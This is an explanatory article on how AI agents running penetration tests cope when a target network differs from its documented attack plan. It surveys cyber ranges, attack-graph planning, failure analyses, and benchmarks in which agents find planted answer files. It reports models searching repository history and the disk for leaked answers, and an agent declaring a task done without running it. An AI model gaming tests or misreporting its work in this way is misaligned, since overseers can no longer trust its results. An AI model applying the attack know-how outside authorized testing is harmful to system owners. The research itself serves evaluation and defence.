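# How AI agents adapt attack plans when a target differs from its description

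## Why a written attack plan may not fit the system it meets

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a criminal does. In a full test, the tester looks the target over, scans it for known flaws, exploits one of them to get in, gains higher privileges, moves on to neighbouring machines and writes a report. People used to do nearly all of this with the help of scanning software. Since 2023, researchers have been handing more and more of it to AI systems. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 papers on the subject, 2 from 2023 and 37 from 2025.

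AI systems often start with all or most of an attack plan that somebody worked out on a different machine. Language models take in many product manuals, security advisories and *write-ups* during training, and some systems look up more while they work. Advisories describe flaws and the versions they affect, while a write-up is a published account of how somebody broke into a particular system or solved a particular challenge. He and colleagues list a 2024 model, Cipher, whose developers trained it on 300 write-ups, and several systems that retrieve entries on known flaws during a test. A system that can repair such a plan endangers many more targets than one that can only replay it against targets that match the record.

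### Agents, challenges and ranges

A language model on its own only produces text. An *agent* is a language model that acts in a loop, issuing commands through tools, reading the results and choosing the next action. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. PentestGPT, an early system in the survey by He and colleagues, could reason about strategy, but a person had to run its commands and relay the results. The loop makes adaptation possible, since a plan can only change in response to results that reach the model. If the scaffold cuts off long outputs or drops earlier results from memory, the model may lose the evidence that its plan has failed.

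Many tests of these agents use *capture-the-flag challenges* (CTFs), security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string, the flag. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about testing at Britain's AI Security Institute, Ghanem (2025) explained that CTFs are easy to grade because a program only has to compare two strings. But players publish their solutions, so a model may have seen the answer in training, a problem called *contamination*. The usual challenge is also small, with at most a handful of simulated machines on a flat network, where each can reach all the others. Because it also has few red herrings and little monitoring, an agent can score well without having to revise its plan.

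A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attack and defence. The UK institute (AISI) describes its ranges as expert-built networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities that form sequential attack chains. Ghanem wanted the ranges to require backtracking and to make the agent apply what it had learned in one part of the network to another. Those requirements are much closer to adaptation than what a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise usually involves.

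### Plans as chains of preconditions

Security researchers had a formal way to write down attack plans well before language models existed. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (2017) describes the attack graph, which breaks the space of possible attacks into single actions. Each action has a *precondition*, which must be true of the target for the action to work, and a *postcondition*, which the action makes true. *Hybrid Privilege Escalation and Remote Code Execution Exploit Chains* (2025) models an exploit this way. Its preconditions are that the attacker already holds certain privileges and that the target has a vulnerable configuration, and its postcondition is a new set of privileges. Exploits form a chain when the privileges gained from one satisfy a precondition of another.

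Someone following written instructions to print a page in a borrowed office, for example, must join the wireless network, find the printer on it and have a driver that suits the model. If the network password has changed, the remaining instructions are useless, even if they are accurate. Some preconditions also depend on other people. *CVE2AP* (2026) uses language models to generate attack paths in which an action may be performed by the attacker, the target system, a user or the surrounding infrastructure.

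Classical planning software searches these chains for a sequence that reaches the goal. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) points out that such software assumes the target does not change, every action has a known result and the planner starts with a complete description. None of these assumptions holds in penetration testing. *HARMer* (2020) describes earlier attempts to deal with this, in which one group of planners gave each action a probability of success and later let the planner work with only a partial view of the target. The 2025 system instead uses a language model to fill in the effects of uncertain actions as results come back, so planning can begin without a complete description of the target.

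A *mismatch* is a precondition that the plan assumes but the real target does not meet. *Recovery* means reaching the goal with a changed plan after a mismatch. *Persistence* means continuing with a plan after the target's responses have given evidence against it.

### Four kinds of mismatch

*Changed identifiers* are, in theory, the mildest kind of mismatch. A write-up gives the payroll server one name and address, but the company under test uses different ones. The plan's logic still holds, but a command sent to the old address usually returns an error or nothing.

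*Changed versions or configuration* can make a step of the plan unworkable. Suppose an advisory describes a fault in version 4.1 of a web-shop program, but the shop under test runs version 4.3, in which the vendor has corrected the fault, or runs 4.1 with the affected feature switched off. The agent may be unable to repair that step and need a different way in. The failure can also be hard to diagnose, because a mistyped command and a correctly typed command meant for another version can produce the same error message.

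*Defences that the description omits* can stop a step even when everything in the description is accurate. For example, a plan may call for trying a list of common passwords on a login page. The description gives the correct software, version and address, but doesn't mention that the page locks the account after five wrong attempts. Some defences are also hard to recognise. A connection that a firewall silently drops looks much like a connection to a machine that is switched off.

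Defenders plant *deliberately false cues* to mislead intruders. For example, they might leave a file of fake administrator passwords in plain view and set an alarm to go off when anyone uses them. Security staff call this bait a honeytoken, and they call a whole machine used the same way a decoy. These cues are a particular problem for an agent that relies on error messages, because the step appears to have worked.

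Real targets mix the four. A server that has moved to a new address has quite possibly had an upgrade on the way.

### What the documents leave out

Careless authors account for only part of this. *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the intent of an attack from its bindings, the addresses, credentials and file paths that tie it to one network. Moving between machines through a shared folder has the same intent on Windows and Linux, but different bindings. ARENA is a framework for testing whether an agent's skill survives a change of surroundings, and its experiment concerned defensive agents. The researchers recorded one staged intrusion in three log formats. Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model in June 2026, detected all five malicious stages in two of the formats but only one in the third. This was a single run, in which the model also exceeded its reading budget,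 so it is weak evidence of how often that would happen and no direct evidence about attackers.

The ARENA paper attributes the wide variation in surroundings to two gaps in public documentation. Catalogues of attacks lack the detail needed to carry out the attacks, and most of their software entries don't include a version. Both findings come from measurements of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK records techniques (single methods, such as guessing passwords), campaigns (particular operations) and the groups behind them.

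Ferraz, Sonaglio and colleagues (2025), in *The Procedural Semantics Gap in ATT&CK-in-STIX*, found that the ATT&CK catalogue does not hold enough information to re-enact an attack. Only 43.0% of its 691 active techniques appear in any campaign. A campaign entry lists the techniques that investigators observed, but not their order, their parameters, or the privileges and environment they required. When the researchers sorted each campaign's techniques by phase of attack and looked for recurring sequences, they found mostly short overlaps, comparable to those between randomised campaigns.

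They also had language models write the missing procedures, and 38 of 101 techniques ran without human help. Most of the failures came from minor configuration or parameter errors, and the success rate rose substantially once people corrected them. This suggests that the models mostly understood the techniques but got details of the machine wrong. The strongest models of late 2026 came after this result and may well do better, but if the catalogue doesn't contain a server's address, even a more skilled agent has to find it by examining the target system.

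The gap in version information is easy to misread. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *AutoSUT*, found that 97.6% of the catalogue's 784 software entries lack any indication of version. Those entries are the malware and tools that attackers used. They are not the software on the victims' machines, so the figure does not by itself show that targets go undescribed. Other counts in the study come closer to the point:

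- The field for a technique's system requirements is empty for all 691 techniques.
- Only 5 of 52 campaigns cite a CVE, the public identifier of a known software flaw.
- Across 20 lab environments for re-enacting campaigns, the catalogue settled 34 of 139 elements. The researchers' software filled in 23 more from hints, and human analysts had to supply the other 82.

The best-documented campaign in the set is a 2025 wave of attacks on Microsoft's SharePoint software, with four CVEs on record. Even its description omits the exact product version and the network layout.

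The study covers only the structured fields of one public catalogue. The original incident reports and commercial databases may contain the versions. An agent can also read prose, but write-ups tend to be too specific. A write-up may give every command in full, but only for one machine, so the agent has to replace details that don't fit its target, rather than supply missing ones as it would when working from the catalogue.

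An attack plan can still work when the description leaves out a detail of the target. The AutoSUT researchers ran one sequence of attack steps against two builds of a small lab, each with a different remote-login program. Every step worked on both builds because the sequence needed a login service that accepted passwords, and both programs provided one. A difference between the description and the target affects the plan only if a step depends on it, so counting differences overstates the agent's difficulty.

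The people who built a network can also be wrong about it. AISI's range Zero Energy imitates a *hardened* company network, one configured to current security practice with known weaknesses removed as far as possible. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the network nonetheless differed from its design because a misconfigured router let the attacking model reach protected internal services without first compromising the outer machines.

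### A small model of the problem

Simple arithmetic shows why recovery deserves attention. Suppose a plan has n preconditions, each of which holds on the real target with probability p, and suppose the agent recovers from any one mismatch with probability r. A step can go through in two ways. Either its precondition holds, with probability p, or it fails and the agent recovers, with probability (1 − p)r. The plan succeeds if every step goes through:

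success = (p + (1 − p)r)^n

The model is purely illustrative, and so are the values in the table.

| Preconditions (n) | Chance that each holds (p) | No recovery (r = 0) | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 11% | 35% | 82% |

In the top row, the description is right nine times out of ten, and the plan meets one mismatch on average. An agent that only replays the plan succeeds about one time in three, while an agent that repairs nine mismatches in ten succeeds nine times in ten. Doubling the plan's length cuts the replaying agent's successes by two thirds and the adaptive agent's by about a tenth.

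An attack program can get a perfect score in a prepared lab without any ability to adapt. Caldera, an open-source program for re-enacting attacks, has r = 0 because it runs its steps as written and repairs nothing. Ferraz and colleagues audited eight of its ready-made sequences, with between 7 and 24 successful steps each, and all eight ran to the end. The lab had the right services and settings in place before the first step, so p was close to 1 and no recovery was needed.

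At the other extreme, their figure of 38 techniques in 101 gives a rough value for p of 0.38. Ten such steps in a row would succeed less than once in 10,000 attempts without recovery, and about 53% of the time with r = 0.9. Techniques vary widely in difficulty, so this gives only a sense of scale.

The formula also shows why a success rate alone cannot distinguish good planning from good repair. The rate equals (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n, so swapping p and r leaves it unchanged. Over ten preconditions, a 60% success rate fits an agent with a fairly accurate plan that repairs half of its mismatches (p = 0.9, r = 0.5), an agent with a better plan that cannot repair any (p = 0.95, r = 0), or an agent whose plan is wrong half the time but that repairs nearly every mismatch (p = 0.5, r = 0.9). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, has this limitation. The security company's test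 suite covers planning, adaptation and recovery from intermediate failures, and average success on it rose from 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Either better plans or better recovery could explain the increase.

The model assumes that steps are independent, but they seldom are. If a write-up describes Linux machines and the target runs Windows, many of the preconditions fail together. This makes the formula too pessimistic on average. With p = 0.9 and no recovery, ten preconditions that all hold or all fail together give 90% success, while the formula gives 35%. But that average combines targets that fit the plan with targets where almost everything is wrong. Recoveries cluster too, since an agent that has worked out a network's new addresses can use them at every later step. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found high variance between runs of the same task among the frontier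 systems of mid-2026, so one successful run is weak evidence of a high r.

The model also assumes a single route to the goal. Three independent routes, each with the 35% chance from the table, give a 72% chance that at least one works, even if the agent repairs no individual step. Switching to another route when one fails is also a form of recovery, but the formula leaves it out. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) showed in December how much this matters. The two models compromised the range in every completed run, although its builders had planted no route through it. Conversely, an agent that misses part of the target may have fewer routes than the network offers, and *AgentCyberRange* reported in June that missing hidden entry points was a weakness.

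Finally, the model sets no budget limit. Recovery takes time and money, because the agent must investigate, try alternatives and sometimes build a new tool. According to Zorz, GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. A 24-hour limit would have cut off at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs, and an assessor would have recorded a much lower recovery rate for an agent that was merely slow. On a defended network, the agent is also limited in how many alarms it can set off.

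The value of r depends on how often an agent notices that something is wrong and how often it then finds a change that works. An agent that notices 70% of its mismatches and repairs 70% of those has an r of about 0.5. There is no reason to expect the same value for a server that has moved, a flaw that the vendor has fixed, a lockout rule nobody mentioned and a file of planted passwords. Testers can try to measure r for each kind of mismatch by changing one feature of a target at a time and running the agent again.

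## Noticing that the system is not as expected

To notice a mismatch, an agent first needs evidence of it in its *context*, the text the model can read when it chooses its next action. This text consists of the agent's instructions, its earlier commands and their output. The agent must then treat the evidence as a reason to doubt its plan. Agents fail at both steps, and the two failures look alike from outside because the agent continues with its plan either way.

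### Evidence that never reaches the context

Sometimes the agent never runs the command that would expose the problem. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, took command-line tasks that an agent could already solve and changed one hidden condition in each. For a task to build a login service, they added a setting that let the program build normally but crash when it started. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 launched the finished program, read the error, corrected the database settings and passed all ten tests. In another, the same model checked that the program file existed and declared the job done without starting the program, so it never saw the error.

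*ACCORD* (2026) examined failed runs by GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The agent acted before it had obtained the information it needed in 8 of 30 failed runs on simulated household tasks and 11 of 30 on tasks in everyday apps. For example, when asked to delete a payment card from every app, it deleted the card from one and assumed that no other app had stored it.

An agent can also have evidence in its context and later fail to use it. *OdysseyArena* (2026) reports on 47 failed runs by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 27 of them, the agent had gathered relevant information but later did not retrieve it or gave it too little weight. Both studies looked only at failures, so they don't show how often agents overlook evidence across all runs. Still, an attack on a large network can take many hours, and a clue from an early scan may matter only near the end.

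### Planted solutions

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) measured what they call *environmental curiosity*, the capability to recognise and investigate observations that are unexpected but relevant. To test whether agents use what they see, they planted a solution that the agent could come across through ordinary actions, a method they call *solution injection*. The solution had to be complete, so that following it guaranteed success.

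They used three *benchmarks*, standard sets of test tasks. Terminal-Bench has command-line jobs such as processing files and administering systems, SWE-Bench Verified has real faults to fix in software projects, and AppWorld has everyday errands in simulated apps for email, shopping and payments. For the first two, they put a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command to the help page, with a note saying that the command "returns the complete solution to this task".

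Two new metrics separate seeing the solution from using it. *Discovery@k* is the probability that, in at least one of k attempts at a task, the agent runs a command that brings the solution into its context. *Interaction@k* is the probability that it opens, runs or calls the solution in at least one of k attempts. Both use the same formula:

metric@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

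Here n is the number of attempts at each task (ten), and c is the number of those attempts in which the agent found the solution (for discovery) or used it (for interaction). C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the ten, are all misses.

Suppose an agent uses the solution in 4 of its 10 attempts at a task. For k = 1, the formula gives 40%. For k = 3, 20 of the 120 possible sets of three attempts include no use of the solution, so the formula gives 1 − 20/120, or 83%. If the agent never uses the solution on a second task, the averages over both tasks are 20% for k = 1 and 42% for k = 3.

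The table shows the rates for single attempts (k = 1). The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting, the Chinese model GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained further on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. The last column is the second rate divided by the first.

| Benchmark | Model | Found the solution | Used it | Used it once found |
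|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 46% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 63% |
| | Command A | 79.7% | 50.3% | 63% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 18% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 11% |
| | Command A | 93.9% | 14.8% | 16% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| | Command A | 90.8% | 6.3% | 7% |

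In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b listed the available commands in its reasoning, including one called "solution", then went straight to the help page for the phone. Passing over the solution hurt its results, because the model often failed without help. It solved 40.5% of AppWorld tasks without planted solutions and 43.1% with them. On Terminal-Bench, where it used the solutions far more often, its success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9%.

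In Engländer and colleagues' Terminal-Bench trials, GLM-4.7 and Command A used the solution in nearly two thirds of the runs in which they found it. Their overall rates are close to 50% because they never found it in about a fifth of runs. The paper's conclusion that agents ignore the solutions they discover in the majority of trials, even under the best settings, therefore does not hold for these two models on Terminal-Bench. It holds for gpt-oss-120b, and for all three models on the other two benchmarks.

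The lapses also varied from one attempt to the next. Over ten attempts, gpt-oss-120b used the planted solution at least once on 82.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 37.1% for a single attempt. An attacker who can run an agent repeatedly may need only one run in which it uses what it finds. Repetition helped much less on AppWorld, where the same model used the solution on only 5.3% of tasks in ten attempts.

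### What raised and lowered the rate

The 37.1% rate is partly due to the prompt, which told the agent to investigate every file it discovered before starting the task. With a basic prompt that lacked this instruction, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23.1% of Terminal-Bench runs. Telling it to explore first raised the rate to 29.3%, and also telling it to be curious raised it only to 30.1%. The instruction to investigate every file also gave the best results on the ordinary version of the benchmark, where the agent solved 44.5% of tasks, compared with 40.0% under the basic prompt.

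More reasoning had a larger effect. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from low to medium to high increased its use of planted solutions on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 28% to 37%. This was partly because the model found more of them, but it also used the solution more often when it had found it, in 46% of those runs, up from 18%. On SWE-Bench Verified, overall use rose from under 1% to 17%. On AppWorld, it stayed near zero at every setting.

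When the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b a dedicated file-editing tool in addition to the command line, its use of planted solutions on SWE-Bench Verified fell from 17.4% to 11.3% in one scaffold and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. A version of Command A trained on software repairs showed the same pattern, although its extra training had not included the editor. All four combinations of model and scaffold solved more tasks with the editor, so an assessor who looked only at success rates would have missed that the agents had become less attentive. The researchers suspect that an agent with a special-purpose tool uses it immediately, without first exploring its environment. Many security scaffolds supply several such tools, so the effect is worth testing there.

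The evidence on *fine-tuning*, further training on a chosen set of examples, is less clear. Engländer and colleagues trained one copy of Command A on a broad range of command-line tasks and another on AppWorld tasks alone. The AppWorld-trained copy solved more AppWorld tasks at the first attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the planted solution in fewer runs (3.7% against 6.3%). With ten attempts at each task, the broadly trained copy also solved slightly more tasks. The researchers attribute these results to narrow training, which they say teaches a model to fetch the information it expects and overlook the rest.

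But this compares two kinds of training, and does not show that either reduced an ability the model already had. The copy trained on software repairs used planted solutions on SWE-Bench Verified more often than the broadly trained copy, in 21.5% of runs against 14.8%. Experience in a domain evidently helps an agent notice things there, provided the training isn't too narrow. The researchers also tried three forms of training meant to make agents more attentive, including one in which files disappeared and came back partway through a task, but none raised the rate.

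### Overlooking the answer or declining to cheat

A model trained not to cheat might notice an unexpected file containing the answer to a test, understand what it is and leave it alone. It would then score the same as a model that didn't notice the file.

To check for deliberate avoidance, Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to classify the runs in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7, acting as the agent, found the solution but didn't use it. The classifier sorted each run into one of five categories based on what the agent wrote in the three turns after each sighting of the solution. No run was classified as one in which the agent suspected a trap. Runs in which the agent said it preferred its own approach made up at most 4.9% on any benchmark. In nearly all the rest, the agent either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it without planning to look at it. The researchers checked 50 classifications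 by hand and found the supporting evidence correct in every case.

None of the five categories was "this would be cheating". An agent that gave this reason would probably have been counted among those that preferred their own approach, so 4.9% is a rough upper limit on how often agents openly objected to cheating. Unstated objections are harder to rule out, because in 44.6% of the cases where gpt-oss-120b left a solution unused on Terminal-Bench, it mentioned the solution and then dropped it without explanation.

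Two further experiments indicate that inattention explains these models' results much better than honesty does. When the researchers put the solution in README.md, a file that agents routinely open and whose name doesn't hint at an answer key, the rate of use was 37.5%, practically the same as for solution.sh. They also interrupted gpt-oss-120b when it found the solution and asked whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task. This raised use from 37% to 53%, though the message gave no permission to use an answer key. When they explicitly told the model to run the file, use rose to 95%.

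The same inference would be risky for newer models, because they differ in their willingness to take a leaked answer. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard programming tasks from three large open-source projects, in a sealed environment with no answers to find. Nearly all of them looked for answers anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. They searched the project's history for a later version with the fix, and some then searched the rest of the disk. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action was inspecting installed packages on a task about a broken build, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering.

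If Claude Opus 4.8 did not use a planted solution, an assessor could not tell whether it had overlooked the file or decided against using it. The models that searched for answers were looking for one particular thing, and an agent can be very good at that and still miss things it isn't looking for.

### Steps that silently fail

A planted solution is also an imperfect substitute for a mismatch between a target and its description. It is unexpected help, and an agent that ignores it can still have a sound plan. The nearest equivalent in an attack is a useful service that no document mentioned. A mismatch causes unexpected trouble, and no one could accuse an agent of cheating for noticing that a step has failed.

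Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, studied this kind of trouble as one of six situations in which agents tend to act on things that are not there. They call it an unexpected transition, meaning that the agent acts and its surroundings don't change as they should. Many of their cases come from a simulated software company, where the agent has to send messages to several colleagues. The researchers built those cases in four steps:

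1. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, carry out the messaging tasks and recorded everything it saw and did.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, picked out the points where the agent switched from one colleague's chat to another's.
3. At each of these points, the researchers replaced the screen that followed the switch with the screen that preceded it, so that the click seemed to have done nothing.
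4. They froze the task there, gave the whole record to each model under test and asked for its next action.

By reading the screen, a model can see that it is still in the first colleague's chat and try the switch again. If it continues with the plan without checking, it types the second colleague's message into the wrong window. In the run that inspired these cases, an agent sent one employee's password details to another this way.

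Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, and used o4-mini to grade the responses. o4-mini was instructed to give the lowest grade when the agent carried on as though the failed action had worked, and the *hallucination rate* is the share of cases that received this grade. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 20.5%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 26.9%. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were all between 38% and 40%. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest rate, 56.4% each.

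These figures are only a rough measure of noticing. The researchers also class some responses as hallucination when the agent saw the problem but handled it badly, for example by giving up at once or inventing the data it was supposed to request. But an agent that repeated its last action without any sign of having noticed the failure received a middle grade, which did not count towards the rate. Gaps of a few points between models also mean little, because o4-mini's grades matched human grades in only about 76% of 160 cases sampled from the whole benchmark.

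The test also stopped after one action. An agent that types into the wrong window might realise its mistake on the next screen. That is too late if the message contained a password, but often early enough in an attack, where a wrong command may lose the agent only a little time. The test therefore probably overstates how often an agent would stay unaware in a longer run. However, it resembles a common situation in penetration testing, where a command produces no visible change and the agent has to work out whether it took effect.

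### Newer models and quieter evidence

Later experiments by Singh and colleagues come closest to checking these results, though they don't repeat either one. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, and let each run continue to the end. Their software, AGNI, starts from a recorded successful run, finds an assumption the agent made, such as that a folder is writable, and makes it false. It keeps a changed task only if the old solution now fails and an adapted one works. The agent gets the original instructions, which don't mention the change.

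On the largest of the three task sets, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4%, and GPT-5.5's fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. Telling the agents exactly what had changed, but not how to respond, recovered 71.7% of the lost performance on average. This overestimates the benefit of noticing alone, because the announcement also identifies the change and lets the agent plan around it from the start.

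Some of the changes produced an explicit error message, but others left almost no trace. In one task the agent had to count how many lines in a set of log files contained each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The researchers stored the same text in a different character encoding, so an ordinary search ran without an error and returned zero for all three words. In one run the smaller GPT-5.4-mini questioned the zeros, inspected the files' raw contents, worked out the encoding and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In one run GPT-5.5 also found the zeros suspicious, but it repeated the search and concluded that the words were absent. An empty result from a network scan is ambiguous in the same way.

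Extra reasoning also helped some models succeed on the changed tasks. Between the low and high reasoning settings, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate rose from 41.5% to 61.9%, and gpt-oss-120b's rose from 22.2% to 35.3%. Kimi 2.6 did best at the medium setting and got worse at the high one. Some of the gain came from better performance overall, since GPT-5.4-mini and gpt-oss-120b also improved on the unchanged tasks.

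Singh and colleagues used a judge based on GPT-5.5 to read the runs and mark how far each agent got in dealing with the change. As an agent, GPT-5.5 recognised that something was different in 80.6% of runs and then revised its strategy in 77.5%. Its main weakness in this test was noticing the change, which it failed to do in 19.4% of runs, while it noticed but didn't revise its strategy in only about 3%. These figures probably overstate its ability, because GPT-5.5 also designed the changes, and the researchers kept only tasks that it had solved at least once.

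None of these experiments involved attacking a system, and none included the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the Zero Energy range without a prepared route, so they must have noticed much that nobody had described to them. We don't know how many clues they missed, because success rates don't measure that.

Recognising a change doesn't guarantee a useful response. xAI's Grok-4.20 recognised the change about as often as GPT-5.5, in 80.0% of runs, but revised its strategy in only 47.1%. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a simulation of ordering goods, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed a blocked port but then counted the shipments stuck behind it as stock it could rely on.

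## Revising the plan or persisting with it

An agent that has noticed a mismatch still has to choose what to do about it. Suppose its plan relies on a known fault in a web-shop program, and the first attempt to use the fault returns an error. The agent has five options:

- *Retry* the step, in case the failure was temporary.
- *Repair* the step, for example by adjusting it to the version the shop runs.
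- *Gather more evidence*, such as the exact version number, before trying anything else.
- *Switch* to another route, such as a weak password on the same server.
- *Stop*, because no remaining route seems worth its cost.

Any of these can be right. Retrying makes sense when the connection is unreliable, for instance, and stopping makes sense when the target has no weakness the agent can use.

Not every agent has all five options. In *SoK*, a survey of 21 works on security agents, Khurana and Jain (2025) rate planning on a five-level scale. An agent at the lowest level follows a fixed recipe. An agent at the third level compares several options and replans locally when a step fails, and one at the fourth also accounts for limited time and steps. On their separate scale for self-monitoring, an agent at the second level reacts only after a clear failure. It would respond to a refused login,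 but not to a search that wrongly returns nothing.

### When carrying on is justified

The number of attempts alone doesn't show whether an agent is persisting with a bad plan. In the invented trace below, two agents have a write-up that lists a maintenance account as a way into a company's file server. Each agent tries that route for five steps without getting in.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
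| 1 | Tries the login from the write-up. Refused. | Tries the login from the write-up. Refused. |
| 2 | Tries it again. Refused. | Checks whether the account exists on this server. It does. |
| 3 | Reorders the options in the command. Refused. | Looks for a newer password in files it can already read. Finds one. |
| 4 | Tries the original command again. Refused. | Tries the newer password. Refused, because the account works only from the office network. |
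| 5 | Tries it again. Refused. | Checks whether it controls a machine on that network. It doesn't, so it switches route. |

Agent A persisted, as agents did when they repeated invalid actions in NetSecGame, a simulated network. Agent B failed, but its perseverance was justified because each step tested a different explanation for the refusal, and the result determined its next step.

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly failures should count against a route. Suppose an agent is 60% confident at the start that a route is open. Each new variation it tries works half the time if the route is open and never if it is closed. After k failed variations, Bayes' rule gives:

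chance that the route is open = 0.6 × 0.5^k / (0.6 × 0.5^k + 0.4)

This is 43% after one failure, 27% after two and 16% after three. The next variation has half that chance of working, or 21%, 14% and 8%. If another route has a 15% chance of working for the same effort, the agent should switch after the second failure. An exact repeat is less likely to work than any of these, because a machine that always responds the same way will reject it again.

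The result changes if the route is hard. If a variation works only one time in ten even on an open route, five failures still leave a 47% chance that the route is open. So an agent can't interpret its failures without some idea of how difficult the route should be.

### Why 200 attacks failed

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents lack such an idea. The researchers ran five open-source attack systems, including PentestGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 against 104 web challenges, 13 practice machines and GOAD, a simulated company network of five Windows computers. They then took 200 traces (records of what an agent did) from failed runs, 40 for each system. Two researchers independently labelled what had gone wrong, then settled their disagreements.

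A failure counted as a capability gap if the agent described the right approach but could not carry it out. It counted as a planning or state failure if the agent had already used its tools successfully in the same run but then lost track of what it was doing.

| Type of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| **Capability gaps** | **42%** |
| Missing tool or wrong command syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
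| **Planning and state failures** | **58%** |
| Context forgetting: the agent loses something it found earlier, such as a password | 18% |
| Premature commitment: it pursues one route without looking for easier ones | 16% |
| Too much exploration: it keeps collecting information and never attacks | 12% |
| Broken chains: single stages work, but the agent fails to connect them | 12% |

Premature commitment is the failure type closest to persistence, and it accounts for about one failure in six. The opposite problem, endless exploration, is nearly as common. Forgetting can also look like persistence to an observer, because an agent may keep failing at a login after forgetting the password it once had.

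The 58% figure depends heavily on the tasks. On the web challenges, which usually take one to three steps, 68% of failures were capability gaps. On GOAD, where a successful attack takes five to ten steps across several machines, 79% were planning and state failures. The sample contains only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents committed early and succeeded anyway.

### Missing estimates of difficulty

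Deng and colleagues trace the planning failures to a single cause, which is that agents don't estimate difficulty as they work. An agent that can't tell whether a route needs 3 more steps or 30 has no reason to leave it. The researchers name four quantities that the systems they studied failed to track:

- *The distance left to the goal.* In a pilot study of 50 traces, GPT-4o misjudged the number of remaining steps by 4.2 on average. It was better at ranking routes by length, with a rank correlation of 0.71, so it often knew which of two routes was longer without knowing how long either was.
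- *The strength of the evidence.* A confirmed weakness justifies more effort than a guess based on a version number.
- *The load on the context.* Three models from 2024 followed 94% of instructions correctly when their context was 40% full, 78% when it was 60% full and 61% when it was 80% full.
- *The record so far*, meaning how often attempts on this route have worked.

When the researchers gave agents such estimates, planning and state failures fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate of capability gaps stayed the same. These figures add up only as shares of the original failures. Of every 100 runs that used to fail, 42 still failed because of a capability gap, 27 still failed because of planning or state failures, and the other 31 presumably succeeded. This would strongly support the diagnosis, but the paper doesn't describe the experiment, so readers can't tell which agents or tasks it covered.

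The paper describes tests of the researchers' own system, PentestGPT v2. They started with GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode and a good set of tools, then added difficulty estimates and a search over possible routes. With these additions, the system solved 77% of web challenges, up from 68%, and took over 11 of 13 practice machines, up from 9, and 3 of 5 GOAD computers, up from 2. Adding a separate memory raised these results to 85%, 12 and 4. Because the estimates and the search were added at the same time, the results don't show how much the estimates contributed.

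A narrower comparison used 30 runs on other practice machines, with GPT-4o. When the system chose its next route without considering difficulty, it completed 68.4% of subtasks and backtracked 12% of the time. With a moderate weight on difficulty, it completed 73.8% and backtracked 34% of the time. With the heaviest weight, it completed 69.8% and backtracked 51% of the time. The researchers used the same runs to choose the weight, so the results probably overstate the benefit of the moderate weight. Even so, the pattern suggests that an agent can switch routes too readily as well as too late.

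On one practice machine, the original PentestGPT obtained the hash of an administrator's password and failed 47 times to crack it. The hash's format pointed to a flaw in how the site compared passwords, which the agent never considered. PentestGPT v2 also failed to crack the hash, but its difficulty estimate rose, so it looked for other ways past the login and found the flaw.

On the other machine, which ran a game with an undocumented protocol, v2 dropped the right route after three failed attempts. This was the only one of the 13 machines that v2 never took over. It could not tell from its estimates whether a route was closed or needed a new idea.

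### How a first plan shapes later ones

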